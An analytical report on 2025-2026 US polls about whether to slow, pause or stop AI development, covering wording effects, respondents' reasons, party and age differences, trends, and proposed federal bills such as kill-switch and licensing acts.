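Leave out the people who weren't sure and rescale the rest to 100%. Safety measures then beat no regulation by 91 to 9, the ban beats no regulation by 79 to 21, and safety measures beat the ban by 76 to 24. The ban counts as a pause, since it has a condition for ending. The example treats mandatory safety measures as a form of slowing, since development would continue but companies would have more to do along the way. It treats no regulation as full speed. (AIPI's questions didn't mention speed, so this is a simplification.)

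Now imagine 100 people who rank the three options as follows:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Pause until proven safe | Slow | Full speed |
| 55 | Slow | Pause until proven safe | Full speed |
| 12 | Slow | Full speed | Pause until proven safe |
| 9 | Full speed | Slow | Pause until proven safe |

These rankings reproduce all three of the rescaled results. If a pollster asks these people to choose between full speed and a pause, 79 will choose a pause. If the pollster also offers slowing, 67 will choose slowing, 24 a pause and 9 full speed. Support for a pause falls because the 55 people in the second row prefer slowing, but would accept a pause if the only alternative were full speed.

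Suppose a third pollster offers full speed, slowing and a permanent stop. The 24 people who most want a pause have to settle for slowing or stopping. If 10 of them choose stopping and 14 choose slowing, the result is 81 for slowing, 10 for stopping and 9 for full speed. "Slowed but not stopped" would be a fair headline for that poll, even though 79 of the same 100 people would rather have a pause than full speed.

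The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) similarly interprets its 63% support for the ban as opposition to having no regulation more than a call for prohibition. This interpretation is convincing for people like the 55, but less so for people like the 24, who preferred the ban even when safety measures were an option.

AIPI's published list of questions and results shows the winning option second in all three pairs. If every voter saw the options in that order, a tendency to choose the second one may have added to the swing, but it would have to be implausibly strong to account for most of the 42 points.

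AIPI found the same pattern, on a smaller scale, with data centers, the buildings that house the computers that run AI. It worded a local ban on data centers identically in two questions but changed the alternative. The ban won 57% to 21% when the alternative was data centers with no rules specific to AI. It lost 38% to 47% when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems would be subject to safety rules and job protections.

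### What survives a change of wording

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026 that asked about general attitudes to AI in different ways. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. Max Roser, the founder of the website Our World in Data, included only surveys with randomly recruited samples, which rules out opt-in polls like CBS's.

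The size of the gap varied a great deal. In Pew's June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse, a ratio of only about 1.6 to one. Pew had a middle answer, which 37% chose. The negative shares in the two surveys are almost the same, so a middle answer seems to draw mainly from people who would otherwise be positive. (The questions also differ in substance, since one was about feelings and the other about effects.)

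This is the opposite of the pattern on pace, where people in the middle seemed to lean toward caution. The two patterns are compatible, since someone with mixed feelings may expect AI to do more good than harm and still want companies to develop it carefully.

Wording also matters when polls ask about human extinction. Quinnipiac found that 73% are concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, which Roser takes to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. YouGov found that 22% agree that superintelligence would kill everyone, and concludes that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. Both figures can be right, since people can worry about an outcome without expecting it.

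None of Roser's comparisons was about pace, but whenever people could choose between more caution and more speed, more of them chose caution. Support for the faster or less regulated side ranged from 1% in one of YouGov's polls to 33% in Napolitan's, where the cautious option included the risk of losing the lead to China.

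## Reasons people give for slowing AI and for not stopping it

At the end of September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll published a question about the pace of AI development, similar to the choice in CBS's headline. It asked which of four options for US AI companies came closest to people's own thinking. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. So 77% wanted companies to slow down or pause, but slowing down alone fell just short of a majority, which is a reason to be careful with CBS's "most Americans".

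Pollsters rarely ask people to explain their answers about slowing or stopping AI, so most claims about their reasons come from comparing answers to separate questions. If most people expect job losses and most want AI slowed, an analyst may suppose that the first view explains the second. That may be right, but the respondents haven't said that they want AI slowed because they expect job losses.

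### People who see good reasons on both sides

The Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey came closer than most to asking people for their reasons. Bryson Gillette, which ran it, listed possible benefits of expert-level AI and asked whether each was a good or bad reason to develop it, then listed risks and asked whether each was a good reason not to. The table gives the share of respondents who called each reason good.

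| Reason to develop | Good reason | Reason not to develop | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases | 83% | Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways | 64% |
| Education and health care for everyone | 75% | Concentration of wealth and power | 63% |
| Faster economic growth | 70% | AI systems coordinating without humans | 63% |
| Addressing climate change | 66% | Military surveillance and automated weapons | 61% |
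| Eliminating dangerous jobs | 65% | Mass unemployment | 61% |
| Competing with other countries | 60% | Systems improving without human permission | 59% |
| New institutions for cooperation | 57% | | |

At least 47% of adults must have seen curing diseases as a good reason to build expert-level AI and harmful goals as a good reason not to build it. Slowing development would suit someone with both views. A pause might too, if they thought the safety work would be quick or the cures could wait.

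Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on how much they knew about what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, about a quarter of the sample, at least 63% must have accepted both of those reasons. Among the lowest scorers, the share was somewhere between 24% and 56%. People who know more about AI therefore seem more likely to see reasons both for slowing it and for not stopping it.

Hopes were weaker for superhuman AI. 58% thought that ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to develop it, while 66% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Consistent with this, 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or held back until it is confirmed safe and controllable, compared with 56% for expert-level AI.

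It is easy to call something a good reason, so these figures probably overstate how torn people are. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, based on a June 2025 survey, used a stricter test. It found that 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high, 25% rated the benefits as high, and only 15% rated both as high. But three in five of those who saw high benefits also saw high risks, about the same proportion as in the rest of the public, so high hopes for AI don't seem to make people less worried about it.

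Pew Research Center then asked people for the main reason for their rating, in their own words. Among those who saw high risks, 27% wrote about AI eroding human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned false information, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other misuse. One man in his sixties objected to AI's speed, writing that it would "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes". Job losses aren't among the four reasons Pew describes, although large majorities expect them when pollsters ask about them.

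Many people are ambivalent about AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 52% said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39% that it does more harm than good, and 9% that it does more good than harm.

### Jobs

Between about two thirds and four fifths of people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, depending on the question. CBS News gave no time frame in May and found 65%. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found 79%. The ten-year time frame may explain part of the difference, since someone who expects little change soon can still expect a lot within a decade. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about "advancements in AI", which also implies future change, and found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities and 7% expected more.

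ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,545 adults from a probability panel between 9 and 13 October, with a margin of error of ±2 points. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 65% saw a high risk that the growth of AI will eliminate many jobs. The percentage matches the CBS figure from May, but the view is stronger, because a person can expect somewhat fewer jobs without seeing a high risk of losing many.

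Workers are much less worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 10% of employed people were very concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, 20% were somewhat concerned, and 48% were not concerned at all. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a broader question that covered reduced hours as well as lost jobs. In that survey, 29% of adults were worried, 41% were not, and the other 30% weren't working, so about 41% of workers were worried.

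Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, inferred that people more readily predict a tougher job market than imagine it hurting them personally. But Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagines self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night.

A general worry about the job market fits with wanting AI slowed, since that would give people time to retrain and governments time to prepare. But hardly any published result links the worry to a preference about pace. The closest is from March, when CBS News found a link between expecting job losses and wanting AI restricted, which isn't the same as wanting it slowed. CBS wrote that support for restriction "perhaps naturally follows" from the views on jobs.

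The "perhaps" is warranted because a general dislike of AI could produce both answers. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 adults, 600 dislike AI and 400 like it. Among those who dislike it, 80% expect job losses and 70% want restrictions. Among those who like it, 40% expect job losses and 20% want restrictions. Within each group, people who expect job losses are no more likely than the others to want restrictions.

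Of all 1,000 people, 640 expect job losses, and 368 of those (58%) want restrictions. Of the 360 who don't expect job losses, 132 (37%) want restrictions. The gap is 21 points even though expecting job losses has no effect on anyone's view of restrictions.

People who already want AI restricted, perhaps because they find it creepy, may also cite job losses because that seems a respectable argument. A pollster could test whether job worries increase support for slowing AI by showing a random half of the sample a forecast of job losses, then asking everyone the pace question. If the half that saw the forecast were more likely to choose slowing, the forecast would be the likely cause.

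### Misuse by people, and AI acting on its own

The Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September has the fullest figures on the most extreme fear. In it, 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Even a remote possibility would fit the phrase "could potentially".

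Other pollsters asked how large the risk is. In September, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. In October, ABC News reported that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI, close to the 38% in Quinnipiac's poll who were very concerned. About a third of the public seems to take the danger very seriously, and roughly another third has a milder worry.

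Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. More people chose humans using AI, by 52% to 33%. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. Because people had to choose, many of the 52% may also worry about autonomous agents, so the result is compatible with CBS's finding that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own.

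Some fears don't fall clearly on either side of that question. In the October poll, 73% rated the risk of AI hacking secure computer systems as high, more than for any other risk, according to ABC News. A criminal could direct the hacking, or an AI system could do it unprompted. Fears about privacy are also hard to place. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report on a February survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to become more secure.

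Slowing the development of new models would do little to stop criminals from using the models already available, though it would give defenders more time before better ones arrive. Loss of control is mostly a danger from future systems, so it is a stronger argument than criminal misuse for a slowdown or a pause. If people reasoned this way, the 33% who worry more about autonomous agents would be especially likely to favor a pause. Splitting Quinnipiac's answers on pace by which danger people feared more would show whether they are.

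On one Quinnipiac question, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This is good evidence that people would accept slower development in exchange for safety, but not that they want it for its own sake, since a person could be eager for new models and still insist on checks.

Distrust of the people in charge may strengthen both fears. Quinnipiac found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much," 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Several of those leaders had called for a slowdown that same month. Many people evidently agree with them about the pace of AI but don't trust them.

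### Data centers and local costs

ABC News reported from the October poll that about two thirds of adults oppose building new data centers in the United States, and even more oppose building them in their own communities. Blocking data centers would tend to slow AI down, whether or not opponents intend that.

In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people directly about their reasons for supporting or opposing an AI data center in their community. They opposed one by 65% to 24%. When opponents were read a list of three possible reasons, 72% said electricity costs were part of their reason, 64% said water use was and 41% said noise was. Among supporters, 77% named job creation, though jobs are also a common worry about AI itself.

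The list didn't include any objection to AI itself, so someone who opposed a data center in order to hold AI back had no way to say so. The prompt may also have raised the figure for electricity. That figure implies that about 47% of all adults oppose a local data center partly because of electricity costs, yet only 38% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center around the same time that AI would negatively affect household utility costs.

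Still, people seem to oppose data centers partly because of their local effects, and not only because they dislike AI. In Annenberg's June–July survey, 60% of heavy AI users opposed new data centers in their area, compared with 64% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Those two groups were 25 points apart on whether AI will be bad for the country. If people opposed data centers mainly because they disliked AI, heavy users should have been much less opposed. *Vast majority of Americans oppose data centers while using AI* (Rowe, 2026) describes a September poll in which most respondents also opposed data centers and 69% said they use AI.

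Electricity costs might explain why so many people oppose new data centers anywhere in the country, since a large data center can affect prices well beyond its own town. Noise and water use can't explain this. Some of the opposition may also come from people who oppose data centers because they object to AI.

### Benefits that a stop would give up

Medical research is the clearest reason to keep developing AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people what impact AI will have in 13 areas over the next ten years, and medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share expecting a positive impact, then the share expecting a negative one. Heavy users are people who used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. The center asked about education, the environment, online news, jobs,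 children's safety and privacy in June and July 2026, and about the other areas in February and March.

| Area | All adults | Heavy users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% / 16% | 72% / 10% | 31% / 27% |
| Government services | 24% / 31% | 36% / 24% | 12% / 40% |
| Education and skills | 29% / 40% | 44% / 31% | 14% / 49% |
| The economy | 19% / 38% | 28% / 34% | 8% / 44% |
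| The creative arts | 22% / 43% | 29% / 41% | 17% / 41% |
| Household utility costs | 14% / 38% | 18% / 38% | 8% / 34% |
| Mental health | 17% / 48% | 23% / 45% | 9% / 47% |
| The environment | 15% / 48% | 21% / 46% | 8% / 54% |
| US competition with China | 5% / 43% | 7% / 45% | 5% / 37% |
| Accuracy of online news | 12% / 51% | 19% / 49% | 7% / 57% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% / 58% | 16% / 57% | 7% / 58% |
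| Children's safety online | 11% / 61% | 13% / 55% | 9% / 66% |
| Privacy and data security | 6% / 69% | 7% / 69% | 6% / 68% |

The optimism about research doesn't extend to medical care. In March, 43% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI will do more good than harm in health care, and 45% said the reverse. Even if AI were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% would want to rely on both together, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. Wanting to use AI while keeping a human involved is much like wanting AI development to continue more carefully.

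People expect less from AI in daily life. ABC News reported that 34% in the October poll saw a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier, about half the share who saw a high risk that it will eliminate many jobs. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected more harm than good from AI in their daily lives, and 34% expected the reverse.

But saving time may matter to more of AI's supporters than science does. When Pew Research Center asked people who saw high benefits from AI for the main reason they did, 41% mentioned efficiency, and 23% mentioned expanded human and technological abilities, including faster scientific and medical progress. People may think of convenience first when unprompted, even if cures are the benefit they find hardest to reject when a pollster names it.

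Polls for *The Economist* also found both hope and worry. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on interviews from 18 to 21 September, starting the day CBS published its poll. In the poll from late May and early June that Weimer described, a majority agreed that AI will alleviate suffering, and 28% expected it to have a somewhat positive effect on their own lives, the most common answer.

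The race with China, President Trump's main argument against a slowdown, seems to be a weaker reason for most people. In an AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, slightly fewer than half of adults said competing with China should be a high priority for the government on AI, while about 8 in 10 said the same about keeping AI under human control. Annenberg's result on China is hard to interpret because the 43% who expected a negative impact may have meant that the US will fall behind or that the rivalry will become more dangerous.

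### People's own use of AI

Many of the people who worry about AI also use it. In February, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots, 24% used them at least daily, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. At least 12% of adults must therefore have both used chatbots and thought AI was advancing too quickly. Most users felt they benefited, with 30% of all adults saying that chatbots help their productivity and 5% saying that they hurt it.

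People also see AI as better for themselves than for society. ABC News reported that in October, 50% said AI is good for them personally and 49% said it is bad for them, but 57% said it is bad for society. Someone who finds AI useful in their own life but worries about its wider effects might well want AI development slowed but not stopped.

Stopping development wouldn't in itself take away anyone's chatbot, because companies could keep offering the models they already have. But respondents may take "stop AI" to mean losing the tools they use, in which case their own use would be a stronger reason to reject a stop than it should be.

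Bryson Gillette published one result that links how often people use AI to how fast they want it developed. Among people who had never used AI tools, or had used them only once or twice, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach to advanced AI, after slow and heavily regulated development. Among people who used AI monthly, weekly or daily, a pause was not among the top three.

People who like AI are more likely to use it, so users' lower willingness to halt AI doesn't show that using it changed their minds. Annenberg's figures also suggest that any effect of use is limited. Heavy users were far more hopeful than non-users about medical research and education, but almost exactly as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Because Annenberg interviewed most respondents twice, it could compare those who took up AI between the two interviews with those who didn't. If the new users became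 more hopeful and the others stayed the same, that would be better evidence that using AI changes people's minds.

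## Differences by party and age, and change over time

Most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is moving too fast, but the gap between the parties varies from poll to poll. In AP-NORC's poll of late September 2026, Labow reported, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. YouGov found a gap of only 5 points in its poll for *The Economist* at the start of June, in which 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly.

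### Whether the party gap widened

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between the party gaps in the two polls. The gaps differ by 17 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points. That margin combines about 6 points for AP-NORC's gap and about 8 for YouGov's, assuming YouGov interviewed roughly 500 people from each party.

AP-NORC also counts independents who lean toward a party as part of it, while YouGov reports independents separately. This probably isn't enough to explain the difference either. Suppose that a third of AP-NORC's Republicans were leaners and that the rest answered as YouGov's Republicans did. AP-NORC's Republican figure would then be 54% only if just 30% of the leaners said "too fast", about half the share among YouGov's independents.

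Part of the widening between the parties is therefore probably real. That would fit the events between the two polls, when executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump rejected it. The national figure barely changed, from 65% to 64%, so a real widening would mean that Republicans became less worried while Democrats became more worried.

Still, party gaps of about 20 points had already appeared in the spring, before the September poll, on questions about how strongly people felt or what they thought of the government's record. The parties were much closer on whether AI carries any risk at all, and in July the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no difference between them.

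| Poll (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 87% | 84% | 1 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 46% | 36% | 5 |
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% | 5 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 89% | 80% | 78% | 11 |
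| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 42% | 28% | 21 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 61% | 58% | 22 |
| Labow, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | not given | 54% | 22 |
| YouGov, September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% | 24 |

The party gap on "very serious" risks in September was only slightly wider than the gap among people who were "very concerned" in March, so it isn't good evidence that the parties moved apart in between. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys also found little change up to July. The party gap on whether the government had done too little was 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer. If the parties did move apart on the pace of AI, they probably did so in August or September. Nobody has published the results by party for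 the same question about pace from both before and after the summer, so we can't be sure.

### How the parties changed places

The longer-term change is much clearer because pollsters have repeated some questions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024 and February 2026. The table gives the share who had little or no confidence in the government or in companies. Each party includes people who lean toward it.

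| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a similar reversal. A Rutgers University-led team surveyed 4,767 people in late 2024 and 5,154 in the summer of 2026. Confidence that AI will act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence hardly changed, at 46%. The reversal therefore appears in both Rutgers' opt-in sample and Pew's randomly recruited panel.

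The simplest explanation is that a different party took over the White House, since people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. The Pew figures fit this well. The party gap in confidence in the government swung by 29 points, from 16 points more doubt among Republicans to 13 points more among Democrats, compared with a 13-point swing for companies. By March 2025, two months into Trump's term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats already had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI, according to another Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026).

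This would also explain why the parties differ more about the government's record than about regulation in general. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want AI strictly regulated, a gap of 5 points. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, the gap was 22 points. Some Republicans who want strict rules may still be reluctant to criticize the current administration by saying it has done too little.

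A change of president doesn't directly explain why views of companies shifted as well. Axios (2026) suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's party gap was only 1 point. Anthropic had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republicans had simply warmed to AI, their views of Anthropic should have improved too, so its small gap is some evidence that attitudes to Trump matter. But the gap may also be small because Anthropic had a much better reputation overall, and companies with good reputations tended to have smaller gaps.

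Axios also suggests that the shift reflects young people's fears about entry-level jobs, since young voters lean left. This explanation can't account for much of the party gap. In the same poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. By generation, the figures were 42% for Gen Z, 33% for millennials, 39% for Gen X and 37% for baby boomers. If Gen Z's share of Democrats were 20 points higher than its share of Republicans, and the millennial share 20 points lower, this would produce less than 2 points of the 8-point gap.

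Republicans may also find the case for developing AI quickly more persuasive. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans in AP-NORC's poll were more likely than Democrats to want the government to prioritize economic growth and competition with countries like China. These are among the main arguments against a slowdown, and Trump has used the one about China. Republicans may have adopted that argument from him or may already have cared about the rivalry.

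The evidence doesn't show a broad loss of worry on the right. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Trump's stance may have kept conservative worry from rising, but it doesn't seem to have reduced it. Republicans were the more worried party for several years, until Pew Research Center (2025) found the two level in June 2025, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

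Republicans are also divided among themselves. The party's populist wing has increasingly clashed with its pro-AI supporters in Silicon Valley, according to Tech Brew (2025). Gallup found that Republicans still trusted businesses to use AI responsibly more than any other political group did, but that their trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any group.

### Young adults

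Whether young people are more worried about the pace of AI depends on how a pollster groups ages. Ortutay and Sanders report that adults under 30 were more concerned about the pace than those 60 or older. But in the June poll, YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. Majorities of every age group said the pace was too fast. The under-45 group includes many people in their thirties and early forties, who on several questions are less worried than those in their twenties.

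The table shows age differences in both attitudes toward AI and use of it. The figures on feelings and jobs come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults. The others come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey. "Frequent use" means using AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

| Age | More concerned than excited | Impact on the US will be negative | AI will lead to fewer jobs | Frequent use | No use in past month |
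|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 47% | 73% | 37% | 15% |
| 30–49 | 51% | 42% | 74% | 46% | 16% |
| 50–64 | 47% | 40% | 72% | 29% | 21% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 30% | 63% | 21% | 34% |

These figures only partly fit the common description of young adults as both the biggest users of AI and its sharpest critics. Adults aged 30 to 49 use AI most often, though those under 30 use it far more than people over 65 do. The oldest group is the most likely to feel more concerned than excited about AI but the least likely to expect it to be bad for the country.

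Young people's pessimism about AI is puzzling because frequent users are generally less pessimistic. In Annenberg's survey, non-users were almost twice as likely as heavy users to expect AI to be bad for the country, with light users in between at 40%. If use were all that mattered, the mix of users in each age group would put pessimism at about 38% among adults under 30 and 42% among those over 65. The actual figures were 47% and 30%, so something about being young must outweigh the link between using AI and liking it.

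Concern about jobs is one plausible explanation. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, while the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 81% of Gen Z expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers.

Yet young workers don't seem especially afraid of losing the jobs they have. Annenberg's spring figures imply that about a third of workers under 30 were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with nearly half of those aged 30 to 49. Young people may be thinking more about jobs they haven't found yet, which Annenberg's question didn't cover.

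People can also use AI without freely choosing to or thinking it's good for them. Among employed adults, 31% told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires it. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers report, said people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Pew Research Center found that most adults under 30 use chatbots, but that they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it. A student may use a chatbot because classmates do, even while wishing that nobody had one.

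Frequent use doesn't seem to remove worry at any age. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. Since 27% of adults use AI daily, about 51% of other adults must have been worried, a difference of only about three points. This is compatible with the much larger difference Annenberg found between users and non-users, because someone can worry about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm.

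Daily AI users aren't much better informed than adults overall. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%.

### What repeated questions show

Changes over time are hard to measure because most surveys on AI are snapshots, as Our World in Data notes. The table includes only questions that the same pollster repeated.

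| Pollster | Answer | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024), 71% (2026) |
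| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024), 30% (summer 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% (February–March 2026), 61% (June–July 2026) |

Opinion of AI got worse between 2025 and 2026, but the size of the longer-term change depends on the starting year. The 8-point rise in the share of people telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good mostly reversed an earlier improvement, returning the figure to about its 2023 level. Pew's measure of concern jumped in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed almost flat since.

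Although the overall share stayed flat, it changed substantially within some age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who said that AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

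Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in pessimism partly reflects people forming an opinion. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected more good than harm in their daily lives fell by only 4 points, from 38% to 34%, while the share without an opinion fell by 7. The dip to 53% in September is within the margin of error, so pessimism about daily life didn't measurably increase over the spring and summer, even as the debate about slowing AI intensified.

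The growth in anger and in expectations of job losses is harder to explain as a return to an earlier level, though both series are short. Opposition to local data centers rose fastest, by 12 points in four months, and it rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. In the same four months, the national figures on AI's overall impact and on whether the government has done too little to regulate it changed by no more than chance could explain.

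None of these series measures support for slowing AI. The AI Policy Institute asked about it in 2023, when 72% of Americans preferred slowing down AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. In a more detailed version of the question, the split was 72% to 15%. Slowing was evidently popular long before the CBS poll, but the later polls offered different choices, so the 2023 figures can't be used as the start of a trend through 2026.

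Comparing polls with different wording can produce very different trends. Going from the institute's 72% to the 47% who chose slowing in Quinnipiac's September poll would suggest a sharp fall in support. Adding the people in that poll who wanted a pause would turn the fall into a small rise, to 77%. Comparing the 49% who told the Sentience Institute in 2023 that AI development was too fast with AP-NORC's 64% would suggest a large rise.

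## What the finding has meant for politics and law

No official or company is confirmed to have cited the CBS poll, and much of the push for AI legislation began before CBS published it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). On 13 September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that three more senators had AI proposals and that senators expected none of these proposals to advance.

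Some politicians do appeal to public opinion in general. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, in essays on the 2028 election, Moran argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast, and Representative Lori Trahan argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters want. Moran's argument shows that a politician can acknowledge voters' worries without agreeing that AI should slow down.

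### What a slowdown could look like in law

Even people who favor slowing AI disagree about what that means. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or internationally. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines it as choosing the speed of development, which could include going faster when society is ready. Leicht complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice, so opponents attack measures nobody proposed and supporters promise benefits that may never come.

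By early December there were several concrete proposals, which differ in whether they would slow the building of new models, the release of finished ones, or neither.

| Proposal | Main requirement | What it would slow |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | Nothing, unless someone uses the switch |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations evaluate advanced models, and the government can block dangerous ones | Release of models judged dangerous |
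| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Release of all advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models must meet government safety standards, and a federal agency can limit how fast capabilities grow | Release, use inside the company and development itself |
| Amodei's plan | Companies must wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next, and the government can block risky training | Development, especially when AI does the research |

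Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Requiring approval before release wouldn't directly stop a company from training a stronger model while it waits, or from using the unreleased one in its own research. It might still slow development indirectly, because a company that earns nothing from a finished model has less money for the next one and less reason to rush it.

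The SAFE AI Act addresses the pace of development most directly. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, are sponsoring it. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

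Limits on computing power or capabilities would both be hard to get right. Inspectors can measure computing power, but a company that improves its methods can build a better model with the same amount. A limit on capabilities would also cover gains from better methods, but the agency would need a reliable way to measure capability, and a company might not know how capable a model is until after training it.

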